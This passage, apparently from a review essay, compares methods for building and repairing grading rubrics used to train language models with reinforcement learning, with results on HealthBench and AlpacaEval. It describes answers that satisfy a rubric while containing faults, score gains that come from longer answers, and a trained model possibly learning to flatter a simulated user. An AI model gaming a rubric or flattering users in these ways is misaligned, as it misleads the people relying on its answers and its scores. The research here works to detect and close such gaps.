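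Dropping criteria individually works less well when several are nearly the same. With a 50% dropout rate, three copies of a requirement are all dropped only 12.5% of the time (0.5³). Yang and colleagues therefore also group similar criteria and keep or drop each group as a whole, which improved results further at every model size. Giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most produced worse results than leaving the rubric unchanged.

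Mahmoud and colleagues propose a low-compute way to decide when to stop training. The model writes answers after being given the rubric, and the software compares how likely the model is to write those answers with and without it. The two probabilities move closer together as the model learns what the rubric rewards. In all four of their main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the training score kept rising almost to the end. However, neither this measure nor dropout can add a criterion that is missing from the rubric.

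Fan and Yoon instead revise the rubric during training. After each stage, a model uses recent answers to clarify one loosely worded criterion, and the software gives more weight to the groups of criteria that the answers often fail. The judge must also check that the required content is present and supported. For Qwen3-4B, this raised the accuracy score on HealthBench's hardest questions from 10.56 under ordinary GRPO to 13.02. But Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, reached 13.28 without changing the rubric. When the researchers retrained the model from the start on the finished rubric, it scored only 9.04. They take this as a sign that the sequence of revisions matters. That may be right, but the finished rubric evidently wasn't better in general.

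### Repairing rubrics before training

A developer can also look for gaps in a rubric before training begins. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious fault. A judge confirms that the answer gets full marks, and a separate model confirms that the fault is real. Another model then revises the rubric so that the answer loses points, and a reviewer checks that the revision keeps the other valid criteria. The process runs for up to seven rounds. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the answer gets full marks until the rubric is revised.

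This resembles the step in Rubricon that writes weak answers to satisfy the current rubric, but here the software also checks each attack and each repair. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite writing the rubrics, average accuracy at picking the better of two answers was 70.1% for rubrics written from the request alone, 74.0% for Zhang and colleagues' method and 77.1% after repair. Describing possible faults without writing a faulty answer gave only 71.7%. The rubrics hardly grew, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them.

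The study then trained three models on rubrics for 2,000 ordinary chat requests, providing an outside test of Zhang and colleagues' method. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred each model's answers to a reference model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for answer length.

| Model | Before training | Rubrics from the request alone | Rubrics from top pairs | Repaired rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
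| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 15.6% | 18.2% | 22.8% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.9% | 30.2% | 31.9% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0% | 41.7% | 41.9% | 42.4% |

Rubrics written from pairs of top answers helped each model more than rubrics written from the request alone, but the advantage fell from 4.7 points for the weakest model to 0.2 for the strongest. One might expect the advantage to grow if comparisons between top answers matter more as a model improves. The decline could be chance, since there are only three models, or Qwen3-4B may have had nothing left to learn from the rubrics.

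Before the correction for length, training on rubrics from top pairs raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's win rate by 12.3 points, and training on repaired rubrics raised it by 11.9. After the correction, the gains were 3.0 and 4.7 points. Most of the apparent improvement from top-pair rubrics was therefore associated with longer answers, much as in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment. Repaired rubrics were best in 13 of the study's 15 comparisons, including all those with a correction for length or style.

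Tkachenko and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench requests, once with Rubricon's rubrics and once with those of Recursive Rubric Decomposition, the strongest rival in their earlier comparison. They then scored both versions on 500 other requests using the physicians' criteria. The version trained with Rubricon's rubrics scored 4.5% higher, a difference of 0.0315 (95% interval 0.0207 to 0.0427). It still scored higher when two other judges rescored the answers.

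The percentage understates the difference. Judging by the reported figures, the model started at about 0.61 and reached 0.70 with the rival's rubrics and 0.73 with Rubricon's, so the gain with Rubricon's was about a third larger. But the interval reflects variation between test requests, not between training runs, and both methods worked from human-written example answers. The evaluation also didn't compare answers without a rubric, which would have shown whether the model had only learned to include more.

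### Adding bad answers to the test

The training evidence for extreme examples mostly concerns the best answers. In addition to the results from Zhang and colleagues and *Rubric Armor*, *RubricHub* reports a test that adds its comparison of two top answers as a last step. With this step, scores rose from 65.0 to 66.2 on HealthBench and from 75.6 to 79.5 on LLMEval-Med, another medical benchmark. None of these experiments tests pairs of top answers against pairs of the best and worst answers, which are closer to what BoRP's teacher receives.

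BoRP's rubric for user acceptance would be awkward to train on, because a new answer has no user reaction to grade yet. A developer could simulate the user with another model, but the model in training might then learn to flatter the simulated user.

The general idea would be easier to test because Tkachenko and colleagues' 1,204 training requests already have physicians' rubrics. The same model could write four more sets of rubrics for these requests, using the request alone, a random pair of answers, the two best answers, or the best and worst answers. Researchers would train a model on each set, with several runs per set because single runs vary. Physicians would then compare the trained models' answers without a rubric. If bad answers supply penalties that the two best answers don't, models trained on rubrics from the best and worst answers should lose less accuracy and concision than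 models trained on rubrics from the two best, even if their HealthBench scores are no higher.
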